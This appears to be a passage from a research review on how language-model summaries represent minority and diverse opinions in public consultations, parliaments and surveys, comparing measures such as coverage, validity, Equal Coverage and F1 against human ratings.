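People's opinions can also get too little space in a summary for reasons other than their number. Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026), in *When Bigger Isn't Better*, had 13 openly available models summarise news stories from left-wing, centrist and right-wing outlets. The models consistently gave centrist perspectives too little space and partisan ones too much. The ten conditional supporters hold a similar in-between position, so a model that sorts opinions into two clear sides could miss them, although the study used news stories rather than residents' opinions.

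### Why the two minorities barely overlap

Few of the participants who felt they were in a minority had written an unusual opinion. Zhu and colleagues measured the overlap between these two groups with the Jaccard similarity, the number of people in both groups divided by the number in at least one. It was 0.090 for tariffs and 0.096 for AI.

Some participants felt they were in the minority even though many others shared their opinions. One was unsure what tariffs would do and wanted more data, as did many others. Another valued AI as a place to talk about trauma without being judged, and felt alone and unsupported. Using AI for support was a common theme, but this participant couldn't have known that because participants didn't see each other's answers.

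One participant with an unusual opinion welcomed tariffs because they restart conversations about race and ethnicity, and another described using AI to grow a culture for fermenting kombucha. Neither felt in the minority. The kombucha brewer had little reason to, because most people would not dispute this use of AI, even though it is uncommon.

The overlap that Zhu and colleagues call strikingly low is higher than would be expected from two unrelated sets of this size. They report that 1.8 per cent of participants in the tariff survey, or 18 of 1,000, were in both sets. Together with the Jaccard similarity and the 108 unusual opinions they found, this implies that about 110 people felt in the minority. If the two sets were unrelated, about 12 people would be in both, and the Jaccard similarity would be 0.06. For AI, the same calculation gives about 20 people by chance, compared with 26 in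 the data. So feeling in the minority and writing something unusual are nearly unrelated, though they may have a weak tendency to occur together.

A council that checks on one kind of minority therefore learns almost nothing about the other. A survey of residents who feel outnumbered would miss a night worker who assumes that everybody wants late deliveries, because she would answer "no" to the question about most people.

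### How large the gap is

Both kinds of minority opinion scored lower on representativeness than other opinions. The table gives the gap on the judge's 0-to-1 scale, and also multiplied by eight to convert it to the raters' five-point scale.

| Group compared with the rest | Question | Opinions summarised | Gap, 0 to 1 scale | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who feel in the minority | Tariffs | 1,000 | up to 0.08 | up to 0.6 |
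| People who feel in the minority | AI in their lives | 1,000 | about 0.02 | 0.2 |
| Unusual opinions | Tariffs | 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.2 |
| Unusual opinions | AI in their lives | 1,000 | 0.04 | 0.3 |
| Unusual opinions | All ten | 300 each | 0.036 | 0.3 |
| Randomly chosen opinions | All ten | 300 each | 0.001 | 0.01 |

People who felt in the minority scored slightly lower than others with every summarising model, on both questions. Across all ten questions, the average gap for unusual opinions was between 0.031 and 0.040 for every model.

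Zhu and colleagues attribute the larger gap on tariffs to minority responses being scarcer, so that models could overlook them. This is consistent with the shares of participants who felt in the minority, about 11 per cent on tariffs and about 20 per cent on AI. But the summarising models were given only the opinions, not who felt outnumbered, so scarcity can explain the gap only if those participants also expressed opinions that few others did. There is little sign of that, because feeling in the minority overlapped little with holding an unusual opinion. Another possible explanation is that many of these participants were on the less popular side of a partisan question. The researchers could test this by comparing the two sides' scores, since they already have the stance labels.

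On the judge's scale, an opinion that drops from full inclusion to complete omission loses 0.5. An average gap of 0.036 could mean that summaries cover nearly all unusual opinions slightly less fully than other opinions, or that they omit one in 14 unusual opinions entirely and cover the rest as fully as everyone else's. The second case is worse for the people whose opinions are omitted.

The town's summary is an extreme case. It reflects the opinions of 85 of the 100 residents and leaves out those of the 15 in the two smallest groups. If the 85 rate it 5 and the 15 rate it 1, the average is 4.4, which looks excellent. The gap between their ratings is four points, or 0.5 on the judge's scale, which is 14 times the average gap for unusual opinions.

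Yet a study of this town could easily find a gap as small as the published ones. Suppose ten residents feel that most others disagree with them, and only two of the ten belong to the neglected 15. The ten give an average rating of 4.2 and the other 90 an average of 4.42, a gap of 0.03 on the judge's scale, although the summary ignores 15 people completely. The gap is small because eight of the ten residents identified by the survey question are not among those 15.

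An inaccurate judge can also shrink the gap, because DeliberationJudge predicts a score close to the average rating when it cannot detect whether a summary contains an opinion. The gap could therefore be larger in the ratings people would give than in the predicted scores.

### Do the summaries cause the gap, or does the judge?

Enríquez and colleagues cite the study as demonstrating that summaries by language models systematically under-represent minority perspectives. They also cite it for an effect of input order, but its current version finds no meaningful sign of one. Every score in the comparison comes from the judge, which may give unusual texts lower scores whatever the summary contains, so the scores alone don't establish that models silence minorities.

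Zhu and colleagues drew random groups of the same size as the minority and found almost no difference from the rest, which shows that group size and chance do not explain the gap. But this comparison doesn't rule out a problem with the judge. A random group contains mostly ordinary texts, so if the judge has trouble with unusual ones, the minority's average will fall and the random group's will barely change, which is the pattern in the table.

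The judge's ratings may be unreliable because it saw few unusual opinions in training and may respond to the form of a text instead of its content, as other judge models do. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) reports that general language models rated the same content about 0.4 to 0.5 points apart on a five-point scale, depending on the language it was in. Models trained to predict ratings, as DeliberationJudge was, showed a similar pattern. These results compare different languages, not usual and unusual English, but an effect of that size would be more than enough to produce a gap of 0.3 points.

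The consistency across models could reflect a universal phenomenon, as Zhu and colleagues believe, or a quirk of the judge. All 18 models summarised the same opinions, of which about 300 counted as unusual, and the same judge scored all the summaries, so a quirk of the judge would affect all 18 results. Real omission could produce the same pattern if every model drops rare content to save space, but better models would then probably drop less of it. GPT-5 is surely better than a model with 0.6 billion parameters at keeping track of 300 opinions, yet no two models' average gaps differ by more than 0.01.

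The choice of model mattered much more in a study of film reviews. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues, 2026) tested whether summaries preserve disagreements between critics. When the models had to reconcile conflicting reviews while writing, GPT-5 and a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters did reasonably well, but smaller or differently trained models did much worse. When a separate algorithm first computed the critics' collective verdict on each aspect of a film, such as plot or acting, the weaker models came close to the stronger ones. The task and measure differ from those of Zhu and colleagues, but the result casts a little doubt on their finding that the gap is nearly the same size for every model.

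None of this shows that the summaries are fair to minorities, since rare content is what we would most expect them to leave out. The gap may come partly from a quirk of the judge and partly from real omissions.

Researchers could test the judge directly by controlling how the summary treats each opinion. They would pair every unusual opinion with a common one of similar length, then write two summaries for each opinion, identical except that one leaves out the sentence stating it. If the judge gave common opinions 0.70 and unusual ones 0.67 when the summaries stated both equally clearly, 0.03 of the gap would come from the judge. The drop in score when the sentence is removed would show whether the judge detects omissions, and whether it detects them equally well for both kinds of opinion. The participants who wrote the opinions should rate the same summaries, because people with unusual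 views may be harder to satisfy, in which case the judge's lower scores would be accurate.

A second experiment would measure how much less of an opinion reaches the summary when few people hold it. In one version of the town, five replies ask for late deliveries and 60 for cleaner air; in the other, the numbers are reversed. A model summarises both sets, and the judge scores the same night worker's reply against each summary. Her text is identical in both comparisons, so any general tendency of the judge to score its wording low would largely cancel out. Most of the remaining difference between the scores would come from how many people share her request.

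In *REFER*, Huang, Fayek and Zhang (2025) used a similar design with political tweets and product reviews. They gave models sets of texts split 75 to 25, 50 to 50 or 25 to 75 between two opposing views, and compared each view's share of the summary with its share of the input. On one of their measures, about 55 per cent of GPT-4o's summaries were unfair, and adding an instruction to be fair made almost no difference. Their main results average over the three splits, so they do not show how much less space a view gets when it is the minority rather than the majority. Their 25 per cent minority is also five times the night workers' share.

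## Coverage: how many distinct viewpoints a summary contains

The average gap that Zhu and colleagues found for minority opinions leaves open whether summaries state rare opinions slightly less fully or omit some of them altogether. Coverage is a more direct test of omission, because it counts viewpoints instead of averaging over people. A researcher sorts the participants into K groups with similar views, calculates each group's average rating r_k of how well the text represents its members, and counts the groups whose average reaches a threshold t:

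C = (1/K) × Σ 1[r_k ≥ t],

where 1[r_k ≥ t] is 1 if group k reaches the threshold and 0 if it does not.

The town's summary was "Most residents support closing the street for cleaner air; some fear lost trade." Suppose the 60 supporters and the 25 opponents rate it 5, the other 15 residents rate it 1, and the threshold is 4. Two of the four groups reach the threshold, so coverage is 0.5, although the summary reflects 85 of the 100 residents. The five night workers count as much as the 60 supporters. A text that mentioned only disabled access and late deliveries would also score 0.5, while reflecting only 15 residents. If each group is weighted by its size, the two texts score 0.85 and 0.15.

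Coverage does not guarantee that every member of a group recognises their opinion in the summary, because the threshold applies to the group's average. If 15 of the 60 supporters rated the summary 1 and the other 45 rated it 5, the average would still reach 4.

### Validity: a check on invented views

A writer who wants high coverage has no reason to leave anything out, including views that nobody holds. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* therefore pairs coverage with a second measure, validity:

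coverage = views in the text that participants hold / all views that participants hold,

validity = views in the text that participants hold / all views in the text.

If a summary lists the town's four views and four more that no resident expressed, such as a demand for a tram line, its coverage is 1 and its validity is 0.5. Someone also has to remove duplicates, because stating one real view in several ways could otherwise raise a summary's validity.

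This matters most when developers train models for high coverage. In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) rewarded a model for covering more of the perspectives on a reference list. Their first matching method often linked several of the model's sentences to the same reference. They switched to one-to-one matching, which pairs a sentence with a reference only if each is the other's closest match, then removes both from the pool. They also added a reward for the share of perspectives in the answer that are distinct.

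One test measured whether answers contained the reference perspectives. A small Qwen model scored 27 when the prompt asked for several perspectives and 47 after training. But neither part of the training reward falls when the model adds a distinct view that nobody holds, so the trained model's answers still need to be checked for validity.

### Three ideas of a fair summary

Even a summary of only real views has to divide its space between them. One idea is that each group should get space in proportion to its size. Another is that a participant's chance of being reflected should not depend on their group. A third is that rare views should get priority, because the council already knows people want clean air and can learn more from five replies about deliveries.

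These ideas lead to different choices. Compare the town's summary (A) with two others:

- B: "Some want cleaner air; some fear lost trade; some need disabled access; some need late deliveries."
- C: the same text with "because they work nights" at the end.

In the table, the score for proportional space is the sum of the groups' shortfalls from their shares, in percentage points of the text. The score for equal chances is Equal Coverage, a measure from Li and colleagues, where 0 is perfectly fair. The table assumes that each reply supports only the statements about its own group.

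| Summary | Shortfall from proportional space | Equal Coverage | Words on the rarest view |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 | 0.25 | 0 |
| B | 35 | 0 | 4 |
| C | 45 | 0.06 | 8 |

Summary A is the fairest if fairness means proportional space, B if it means equal chances, and C if it means priority for rare views. Justified representation, a rule for choosing slates, also protects small groups, but only those above a certain size.

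B's defect is that it reads as if the town had four equal camps. Numbers would fix this without extra words: "Sixty want cleaner air; 25 fear lost trade; ten need disabled access; five need late deliveries." With the proportions stated, the summary doesn't have to give larger groups more space.

The choice of criterion can also change which system looks better. *WARP* (Thakur, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) tested ways of selecting reviews for a language model to summarise. One method matched the mix of positive and negative reviews in the whole collection, and another picked reviews that differed as much as possible in sentiment. When five judge models assessed whether the answers showed how common each view was, the first method led by 8 percentage points. When the judges assessed only whether all perspectives appeared, the lead disappeared. For example, if 40 per cent of a hotel's guests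 complain about noise, a summary that mentions "an occasional complaint" includes their view but misleads the reader about how common it is.

### Equal Coverage and Coverage Parity

Early work on language models judged summaries by whether they gave each group proportional space. *Fair Abstractive Summarization of Diverse Perspectives* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested nine models on tweets, reviews and transcripts. It counted a summary as unfair if any group's share of it was less than 80 per cent of the group's share of the source. By this rule, 74 per cent of GPT-4's summaries of Amazon reviews were unfair. The rule is strict for these summaries, because each draws on only eight reviews, which can have up to five different star ratings. The human-written summaries in the data also did badly, so matching a human summary does not show that a summary is fair. Adding a definition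 of fairness to the prompt only reduced GPT-3.5's share of unfair summaries from 51 to 47 per cent.

Li and colleagues object that dividing a summary's space in proportion to how many people hold each opinion ignores repetition. In their example, two-thirds of a product's reviews are positive and mostly discuss the same two topics, while the negative third covers four topics. A writer who gives the positive reviews two-thirds of the space has to repeat points or cut the complaints. Similarly, if 60 of 100 residents all want cleaner air, a 100-word summary does not need to spend 60 words on that opinion.

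Equal Coverage avoids this because a single statement can reflect many replies. To calculate it, one language model splits the summary into simple statements. A second model, trained to recognise when one text implies another, estimates the probability that each reply implies each statement.

To test Equal Coverage, Li and colleagues chose 25 sets of Amazon reviews for which Equal Coverage and proportional space gave conflicting results about the summary's fairness. Three people rated each summary, and their ratings matched Equal Coverage in 17 cases and proportional space in 8. This supports Equal Coverage, though only for short product reviews and summaries by one model.

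Equal Coverage gives a perfect score to a summary that ignores everyone equally. For example, "The council received 100 replies" would get the perfect score of 0 if no reply implied it. The published results suggest that this is a problem in practice. Sentences drawn at random from the source texts scored at least as well as all 13 language models on all five datasets. Few other texts imply a randomly drawn sentence, so every group's coverage is probably low and the differences between groups are small. Equal Coverage needs to be paired with a measure of how much of the input the summary reflects.

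Coverage Parity also measures which group a model favours, but errors in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose a model summarises consultations in ten towns, each with equal numbers of supporters and opponents. If it favours supporters in five towns and opponents by the same margin in the other five, it scores 0 even though all ten summaries are biased.

Li and colleagues found that the models' leans depended on the kind of text. All 13 models over-represented left-leaning tweets, while most over-represented right-leaning news articles. They favoured tweets that supported a proposal or person, but news articles that opposed a claim. An organiser therefore cannot use a test on one kind of text to correct for a model's lean on another. With the Amazon reviews, almost all the models over-represented whichever sentiment was more common in the input, a bias that would under-represent the town's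 small groups.

### OvertonBench: coverage as people judge it

In OvertonBench, the benchmark of Poole-Dayan and colleagues, participants decide both what the viewpoints are and whether a text covers them. The name refers to the Overton window, the range of views a society treats as acceptable. Each of the 1,208 participants rated the eight models' answers, answered three of 60 questions in their own words, and voted agree, disagree or neutral on at least ten statements by other people. Software then grouped participants by their votes, using a version of the Polis method. An answer covers a group's viewpoint if the group's average rating of it is at least 4 out of 5.

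Adjusted for differences between questions, coverage ranged from 0.35 for Gemma 3 to 0.42 for DeepSeek V3. It reaches only 0.69 even if a viewpoint counts as covered when any of the eight answers covers it. Average coverage is 0.48 when groups are weighted by size. Covering only the largest group on every question would have scored 0.52 on this weighted measure, and only DeepSeek V3 scored higher.

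These scores are not directly comparable with those of summaries. The models answered the questions without seeing any participant's opinion, so the study measures which views they produce without that input. A model with 100 replies in its prompt should be able to cover them more easily.

Coverage scores can depend heavily on very small groups. On a question about Russia as an ally, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick each covered four of eight viewpoints, for a coverage of 0.5. When each viewpoint is weighted by the number of people who hold it, Claude scored 0.07 and Llama 0.86. The published percentages imply that 59 people answered this question. The four viewpoints that Claude covered were held by one person each, while the four that Llama covered were held by 51 people in total. When only one person holds a viewpoint, that person's rating alone decides whether it counts as covered.

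A small group's average rating varies more by chance than a large group's. Suppose all the town's residents are equally likely to rate a summary 5 or 2, whatever their views. A group's average reaches the threshold of 4 if at least two-thirds of its members choose 5. The five night workers would reach it 19 per cent of the time, and the 60 supporters less than 1 per cent. If typical ratings were above the threshold, small groups would miss it more often than large ones. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest another reason why models often miss the majority viewpoint, which is that people who share a view may still disagree about whether an answer represents it.

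The exact threshold matters less for the best models than for the rest. When Poole-Dayan and colleagues lowered it to between 3.6 and 3.9, the top three stayed the same, but typically about five of the 28 pairs of models changed order.

### Simulated lawmakers over five rounds

Coverage can also guide the writing of a text. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, used it to study group statements for six Swiss parties. Augmented democracy is the idea that software agents could help people take part in more political decisions. In this study, GPT-4o-mini simulated 138 real lawmakers, using a structured record of each one's votes, speeches and other documents from 2003 to 2023. The simulated lawmakers discussed 12 proposals that went to popular votes between 2024 and 2026. The study used GPT-4o-mini because its training data ended before these votes.

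For each party and proposal, the simulated lawmakers first wrote down their positions, which had to match how the real lawmakers voted. A mediator model then drafted four statements of at most 200 tokens, roughly 150 words. The simulated lawmakers rated all four, and the mediator received their comments on the best one before drafting four more. This went on for five rounds. Gudiño-Rosero grouped the lawmakers into factions by their actual votes and counted a faction as covered by a draft if its members' average rating of that draft was at least 3.75. He averaged coverage over the four drafts in each round and subtracted the coverage of the party's own press release, which the same simulated lawmakers had rated.

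After five rounds, the drafts covered reliably more factions than the press release in 47 of 62 cases. The table shows the results by party, the results when a model rated the texts based on lawmakers' speeches about the proposals themselves, and how closely the two kinds of rating agreed for press releases.

| Party | Higher coverage, ratings from past records | Higher coverage, ratings from speeches | Correlation of the two ratings |
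|---|---|---|---|
| Social Democrats | 10 of 12 | 7 of 9 | 0.68 |
| Greens | 9 of 12 | 7 of 8 | 0.54 |
| The Centre | 9 of 10 | 6 of 7 | 0.25 |
| FDP.The Liberals | 9 of 10 | 3 of 7 | 0.43 |
| Swiss People's Party | 7 of 11 | 5 of 8 | 0.22 |
| Evangelical People's Party | 3 of 7 | 1 of 3 | not given |

The evidence is strongest for the Social Democrats and the Greens, where the drafts do better under both methods and the ratings agree moderately well. For the Liberals, most of the drafts' advantage disappears when the ratings are based on speeches. The correlations for the Centre and the People's Party are low, so the simulated lawmakers from these parties may represent the real ones poorly.

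The design of the comparison also favours the drafts, because the mediator could revise its text in response to the raters' comments, while the press officers wrote for the public and may have wanted the party to look united. A fairer test would have the real lawmakers rate both texts. It is also unclear what the ratings measure. The software derived them from a sentence in which each simulated lawmaker said how far it agreed with the statement, which is closer to endorsing a text than to finding one's own opinion in it.

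One published example shows what the extra coverage may consist of. The Centre's press release against a climate fund and the mediator's statement are both about 120 words long, and both mention the budget and taxes. The mediator's statement also mentions the burden on cantons, overlap with existing funds and the danger of centralisation, but leaves out the party's point about biodiversity spending. It includes more of the reasons for opposing the fund, but a voter could not learn from it whether anyone in the party disagreed. Gudiño-Rosero makes the same point about coverage in general, that a statement can merge minority concerns into a single position and hide a dispute that voters need to see.

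The study is also relevant to whether summarising in stages helps small groups. In one variant, a separate mediator summarised each faction before the party's mediator combined the results. Coverage rose for the Greens and the Centre but fell for the other parties tested, so neither method is clearly better.

### Combining positions before writing

The mediator selects which views to include while it writes. In their study of film reviews, Aghaebe and colleagues separated these steps by combining the critics' verdicts before writing, a method they call belief-level aggregation. A language model extracts each critic's verdicts on seven aspects of a film, and an algorithm searches for the set of verdicts with the smallest total difference from the critics' own. A language model then turns each combined verdict into a sentence and merges the sentences into a summary.

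Suppose the town's software recorded only whether each resident wanted the street closed, and 60 said yes and 25 no. The answer "yes" conflicts with 25 replies and "no" with 60, so the algorithm picks "yes". Aghaebe and colleagues present their method as an alternative to majority voting, but it selects the majority's answer when the algorithm adds up conflicts and treats each aspect separately. The summary then reflects the opponents' view only if the software also records how divided the residents were. A fixed list of aspects may also leave out some requests. If deliveries are not on the list, the software cannot record a request for late deliveries.

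Comparing the same prompt with and without the step of combining verdicts first can show whether that step preserves conflict better than prompting alone. The prompt asks the model to fuse several texts into one. GPT-4.1 scored each summary from 1 to 10 on how explicitly it showed the critics' disagreements.

| Summarising model | Prompt applied to the reviews | Same prompt after combining verdicts |
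|---|---|---|
| Llama, 3 billion parameters | 1.2 | 6.6 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 3.3 | 6.8 |
| Qwen, 4 billion | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 6.4 | 6.5 |
| GPT-5 | 6.7 | 5.4 |

The extra step substantially improved the two Llama models' summaries on this measure, made almost no difference to the Qwen models' and made GPT-5's worse. Aghaebe and colleagues also read the summaries of 50 films and found that, among those written directly from reviews, GPT-5's separated majority from minority views most systematically. A town that has to use a small model on its own computers may therefore benefit from combining positions first. These results give a council with access to a strong model no reason to expect that step to improve the treatment of conflicting views, though the list of extracted positions could still be useful as a record that residents can check.

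### How grouping and length change the result

Coverage, like Equal Coverage, can be criticized for depending on how the researcher groups people. With four groups, the town's summary scores 0.5. If the researcher merges the ten conditional supporters and the five night workers into one group, two of three groups reach the threshold and coverage is 0.67. If she instead counts all 15 as supporters, only two groups remain. The enlarged group's average rating is 4.2, both groups reach the threshold, and coverage is 1. In all three cases, the residents' ratings are the same and the summary omits two requests.

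Coverage also depends on how the researcher divides participants into groups. If the researcher splits the 60 supporters into parents and others, coverage becomes three out of five, or 0.6. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* warns that whenever views count equally, splitting one view into two increases its influence even though nobody has changed their mind. Weighting groups by size removes this effect, but then small groups like the night workers hardly affect the score.

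Grouping people by their own votes, as in OvertonBench, leaves less of the decision to the researcher. Poole-Dayan and colleagues argue that such groups reflect how participants themselves see one another's views. The method works only if people vote on the statements that would distinguish them. If each of the town's 100 residents voted on ten of the others' statements at random, a given night worker would have a 65 per cent chance of seeing none from the other four. The software would then have little evidence that the five agree. Gudiño-Rosero found that his results changed little with the number of factions, but he compared two texts using the same factions each time, and such a comparison is less sensitive to grouping than the level of coverage is.

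Some researchers avoid grouping people. PluralEval, the method in *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026), breaks replies into separate, non-overlapping claims and checks how many of them a model's text covers. A resident who wants cleaner air and late deliveries can then contribute to both claims. In the same study, models covered fewer views once a user had revealed their own belief, so an official should keep personal opinions out of the prompt. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) compares model output with individual human responses, which requires no categories. But if every reply counts once, the 60 supporters again outweigh the five night workers.

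Length is easier to control than grouping. Li and colleagues set summaries at 50 or 100 words, depending on the dataset, and Gudiño-Rosero capped the mediator's drafts. Without a limit, a model can raise its coverage by writing more. But a strict limit can leave too little room for detail, and people may want more than a mention. On the scale that Zhu and colleagues used, a summary that contains the main idea of an opinion but has gaps gets a 3. A night worker who had explained why she needs late deliveries might give "Some need late deliveries" no more than a 3, and her group would then miss a threshold of 4 even though the summary includes its request. A council comparing two models should fix the groups, the threshold and the length before it sees either summary.

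## Accuracy to the record in parliaments and public consultations

A summary can cover every viewpoint in the town, contain no invented ones, and still mislead the council by reporting that shopkeepers asked for late deliveries, when it was the night workers who did. Accuracy to the record is a stricter standard. It requires that the people to whom a text attributes something did say it, with that meaning, and about as often as the text indicates. A text can fail in four ways:

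- Invention: "Some residents want a tram line." Nobody asked for one.
- Omission: The town's original summary left out the requests for disabled access and late deliveries.
- Merging: "Fifteen residents want exemptions for some vehicles." Ten want access for disabled drivers and five want late deliveries, so a council that let disabled drivers in might think it had satisfied all 15.
- Wrong attribution: "Shopkeepers want late deliveries." Crediting someone with the opposite of their position also belongs here.

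Wrong totals usually come from misclassified replies. If software files two of the five delivery requests under "loss of trade", the council sees three requests for deliveries, and 27 worries about trade instead of 25.

Attributing opinions to the right person matters most in a parliament, where voters hold named members to account. Summaries of public consultations rarely name anyone, and officials mainly need an accurate list of the arguments and a rough count of how many people made each one.

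### Reconstructing each speaker from the summary

In *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, Cunningham, Cross and Greene tested five models on 50 European Parliament debates from 2005 and 2006, containing 1,242 speeches in total. They chose that period because the Parliament still published official translations of its debates then. Each model summarised every debate in four ways, using each way on both the English translation and the original multilingual transcript, which produced 2,000 summaries.

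Standard automatic measures compare a whole summary with its whole source, regardless of who said what. In the researchers' invented example, John supports spending more on doughnuts, Paul calls the proposal a waste of money, and Ringo would rather buy pastries. BERTScore, a common measure of similarity in meaning, is 0.72 for a summary that swaps John's and Paul's positions, but only 0.62 for an accurate paraphrase.

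Cunningham and colleagues therefore score each speaker separately. A second model, Qwen3, receives only the summary and a speaker's name, and writes down what the summary attributes to that person. BERTScore then compares this reconstruction with the original speech. In the doughnut example, the swapped summary now scores 0.50, a summary without Ringo 0.51 and the paraphrase 0.56. The ranking is right, but a faithful summary that stays close to the original wording scores 0.77, so the measure still penalises rewording heavily. Differences between models' scores may partly reflect their style. The reconstructions seem reliable, since three experts who checked 30 of them judged 96 per cent accurate.

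The researchers' published regression can be used to calculate the expected score for speakers at different points in a debate. The table compares a single prompt with the full staged method, which sorts the speeches' content into positions, issues, arguments and proposals before combining it.

| Model | First speaker, one prompt | Middle, one prompt | Last, one prompt | First, staged | Middle, staged | Last, staged |
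|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.46 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Phi-4 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

With one prompt, the Claude models favoured early speakers, while the two small models, Phi-4 and Gemma 3, favoured late ones and omitted many in the middle entirely. GPT-5 had the weakest order effect. Some of the pattern could be legitimate, because the first speakers in a debate often present the proposal or speak for a whole party group. But different models favoured different ends of the same debates, so the content of the speeches cannot be the only cause.

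The staged method made the scores more even across speakers, though with the Claude models this was partly because the first speaker's score fell. The more even scores also depended on sorting the material by type. Without this step, when the models summarised each speech and combined the results directly, Phi-4's expected score was 0.08 for a middle speaker and 0.55 for the last one, a much larger gap than with a single prompt. For middle speakers, the choice of model mattered more than the method. They scored higher with GPT-5 and a single prompt than with Claude Sonnet 4 and the staged method.

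Telling the models to give all speakers equal attention did not reduce the order effect. With GPT-5 it even lowered the expected score of a middle speaker from 0.42 to 0.28.

Speakers of languages with less material online also scored lower. This gap was clear with the Claude models, and staging did little to close it. It remained when the models worked from the official English translations. Cunningham and colleagues suspect that these translations lost information, since translators often went through a third language. The measure could also produce a gap between equally faithful summaries, because it compares an English reconstruction with a speech in its original language, using software that is probably weaker in the less common languages. Scoring the reconstructions against the English translations as well would help to separate the two explanations.

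The Claude models' summaries also included more of what left-of-centre members said than of what others said, as did Phi-4's once staging had reduced the order effect. The difference came mainly from omitting points rather than misrepresenting them. The party analysis adjusts for speaking order but not for language or speech length, and short speeches are easier to cover in full, so it is not certain that the members' politics caused the difference.

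### Why order mattered in one test and not in another

In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, Zhu and colleagues looked for an effect of the order of opinions on how well models represented them, and found none. They gave GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-30B the first 500 and then all 1,000 opinions on tariffs and on AI, and plotted the average representativeness score for each part of the list. The scores fluctuated but showed no consistent upward or downward trend.

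The two results are compatible because the studies measure different things. If a model ignores the middle third of the town's 100 replies, a supporter of cleaner air in that third will still find her opinion in the summary, because supporters at the start and end of the list wrote the same thing. The omission would not lower her score on Zhu and colleagues' measure, but she would score zero on the parliamentary measure, which counts only what appears under her own name.

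Repetition protects only common opinions. If only one night worker had replied, her place in the list could determine whether the summary mentions deliveries at all, yet an average over hundreds of mostly common opinions would hardly change. A test for upward or downward trends could also miss a dip in the middle. One of the two models, GPT-5-mini, is a smaller relative of GPT-5, which had the weakest order effect in the parliamentary study. A better test for consultations would move one unusual reply to different places in the same list and check each time whether the summary includes it.

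The British Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) describes a simple precaution. The tool goes through the responses several times, in a new random order each time, and then merges the themes it has found. The same people's responses are therefore not always in the middle of the sequence, though the tool may still miss a rare point.

### Four readings of the same comments

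Models can disagree about what people argued even when they take every comment into account. Najera and colleagues found this when four models sorted 1,260 public comments on a US Department of Agriculture rule into themes. The rule applied to shops that accept food benefits and affected some 260,000 retailers and 47 million people. The models labelled each comment's stance and main argument, first in their own words and then using 17 categories that experts had drawn up for the same comments in an earlier study.

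| Result for a comment | Own words | Expert list |
|---|---|---|
| All four models give the same argument | 1.4% | 29.9% |
| Two different arguments | 13.9% | 49.0% |
| Three or four different arguments | 78.3% | 12.4% |
| Models disagree on support or opposition | 6.3% | 8.7% |

The researchers grouped labels with similar meanings, but differences in vocabulary probably still inflate the figures in the first column. Vocabulary cannot explain the figures in the second column, where all the models chose from the same list and disagreed on 70 per cent of the comments.

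Ordinary accuracy scores did not reveal this because they measured stance, which has only two possible answers. With the expert list, the models identified the stance correctly in 91 to 93 per cent of the 150 comments the researchers had labelled themselves. For the main argument, accuracy ranged from 70 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 41 per cent for Mistral Medium. When the models used their own words, Mistral Medium was the most accurate of the four on stance, so an agency that chose a model by that score would have picked the one that was worst at identifying arguments.

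Two models can label a comment differently without either misreading it. A convenience store worker wrote that customers who don't use food benefits want other products, and that fixed quantities of fresh food would spoil. GPT-5.4 labelled the argument "small store burden" and Gemini labelled it "Inventory waste". Both labels fit, but each leaves out part of the argument because the models give each comment only one label.

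Other differences are harder to reconcile. A dietetic intern in rural Wisconsin wrote that families there depend on small local shops. Gemini labeled the comment "Improves participant nutrition", while a human annotator labeled it "Rule changes accelerate food insecurity". The first label reads like an argument for the rule and the second like an argument against it.

Such differences can matter in court. In notice-and-comment rulemaking, a US agency publishes a proposed rule, invites comments and answers them when it issues the final version. Both the comments and the answers become part of the administrative record, the evidence a court uses to review the rule if someone challenges it. Courts expect an agency to respond to significant comments, and a point can be significant even if only one person makes it. Leaving out a rare argument is therefore a greater legal risk than miscounting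 a common one, because an official who works from a model's labels may leave that argument unanswered, and a court may later find it in the original comments, which remain in the record.

Najera and colleagues propose an "Interpretive Audit Pipeline", in which an agency would run several models on the comments, keep each model's label instead of merging them, and have people read the comments on which the models disagree. The agency would report the distribution of themes as well as accuracy on stance.

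The amount of human reading depends on which comments the agency chooses to check. If the models label arguments in their own words, almost every comment would need a human reader. With the expert list, 266 comments (21 per cent) have three or more arguments or a disputed stance, which is a manageable number. But a list made in advance can hide a new argument, and models can agree on the same mistake, so a reader should also check some of the undisputed comments.

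### How government tools compare with human coders

British government tools can assign several themes to one response. Consult, from the government's Incubator for AI, drafts a list of themes for each question, which officials edit, and then matches each response with the themes on the list. The Department for Transport's tool, CAT, works in a similar way. The teams that developed the tools also evaluated them, mainly with the F1 score:

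F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Here, recall is the share of the human coder's themes that the tool also assigned, and precision is the share of the tool's themes that the coder also assigned. If a resident asks for cleaner air and late deliveries, and the coder assigns both themes but the tool assigns only cleaner air, precision is 1, recall is 0.5 and F1 is 0.67. The evaluations average F1 over all responses.

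In *Consult Evaluation*, Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025) had officials correct the themes Consult assigned in the Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures. The Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) did the same on a larger scale for a welfare reform consultation, with 125 reviewers and 87,738 responses.

| Test | Did coders see the tool's answer first? | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
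| Consult, cosmetic procedures | Yes | 0.76 |
| Consult, welfare reform | Yes | 0.82 |
| CAT, live consultations | Yes | 0.93 |
| CAT, blind test | No | 0.75 |

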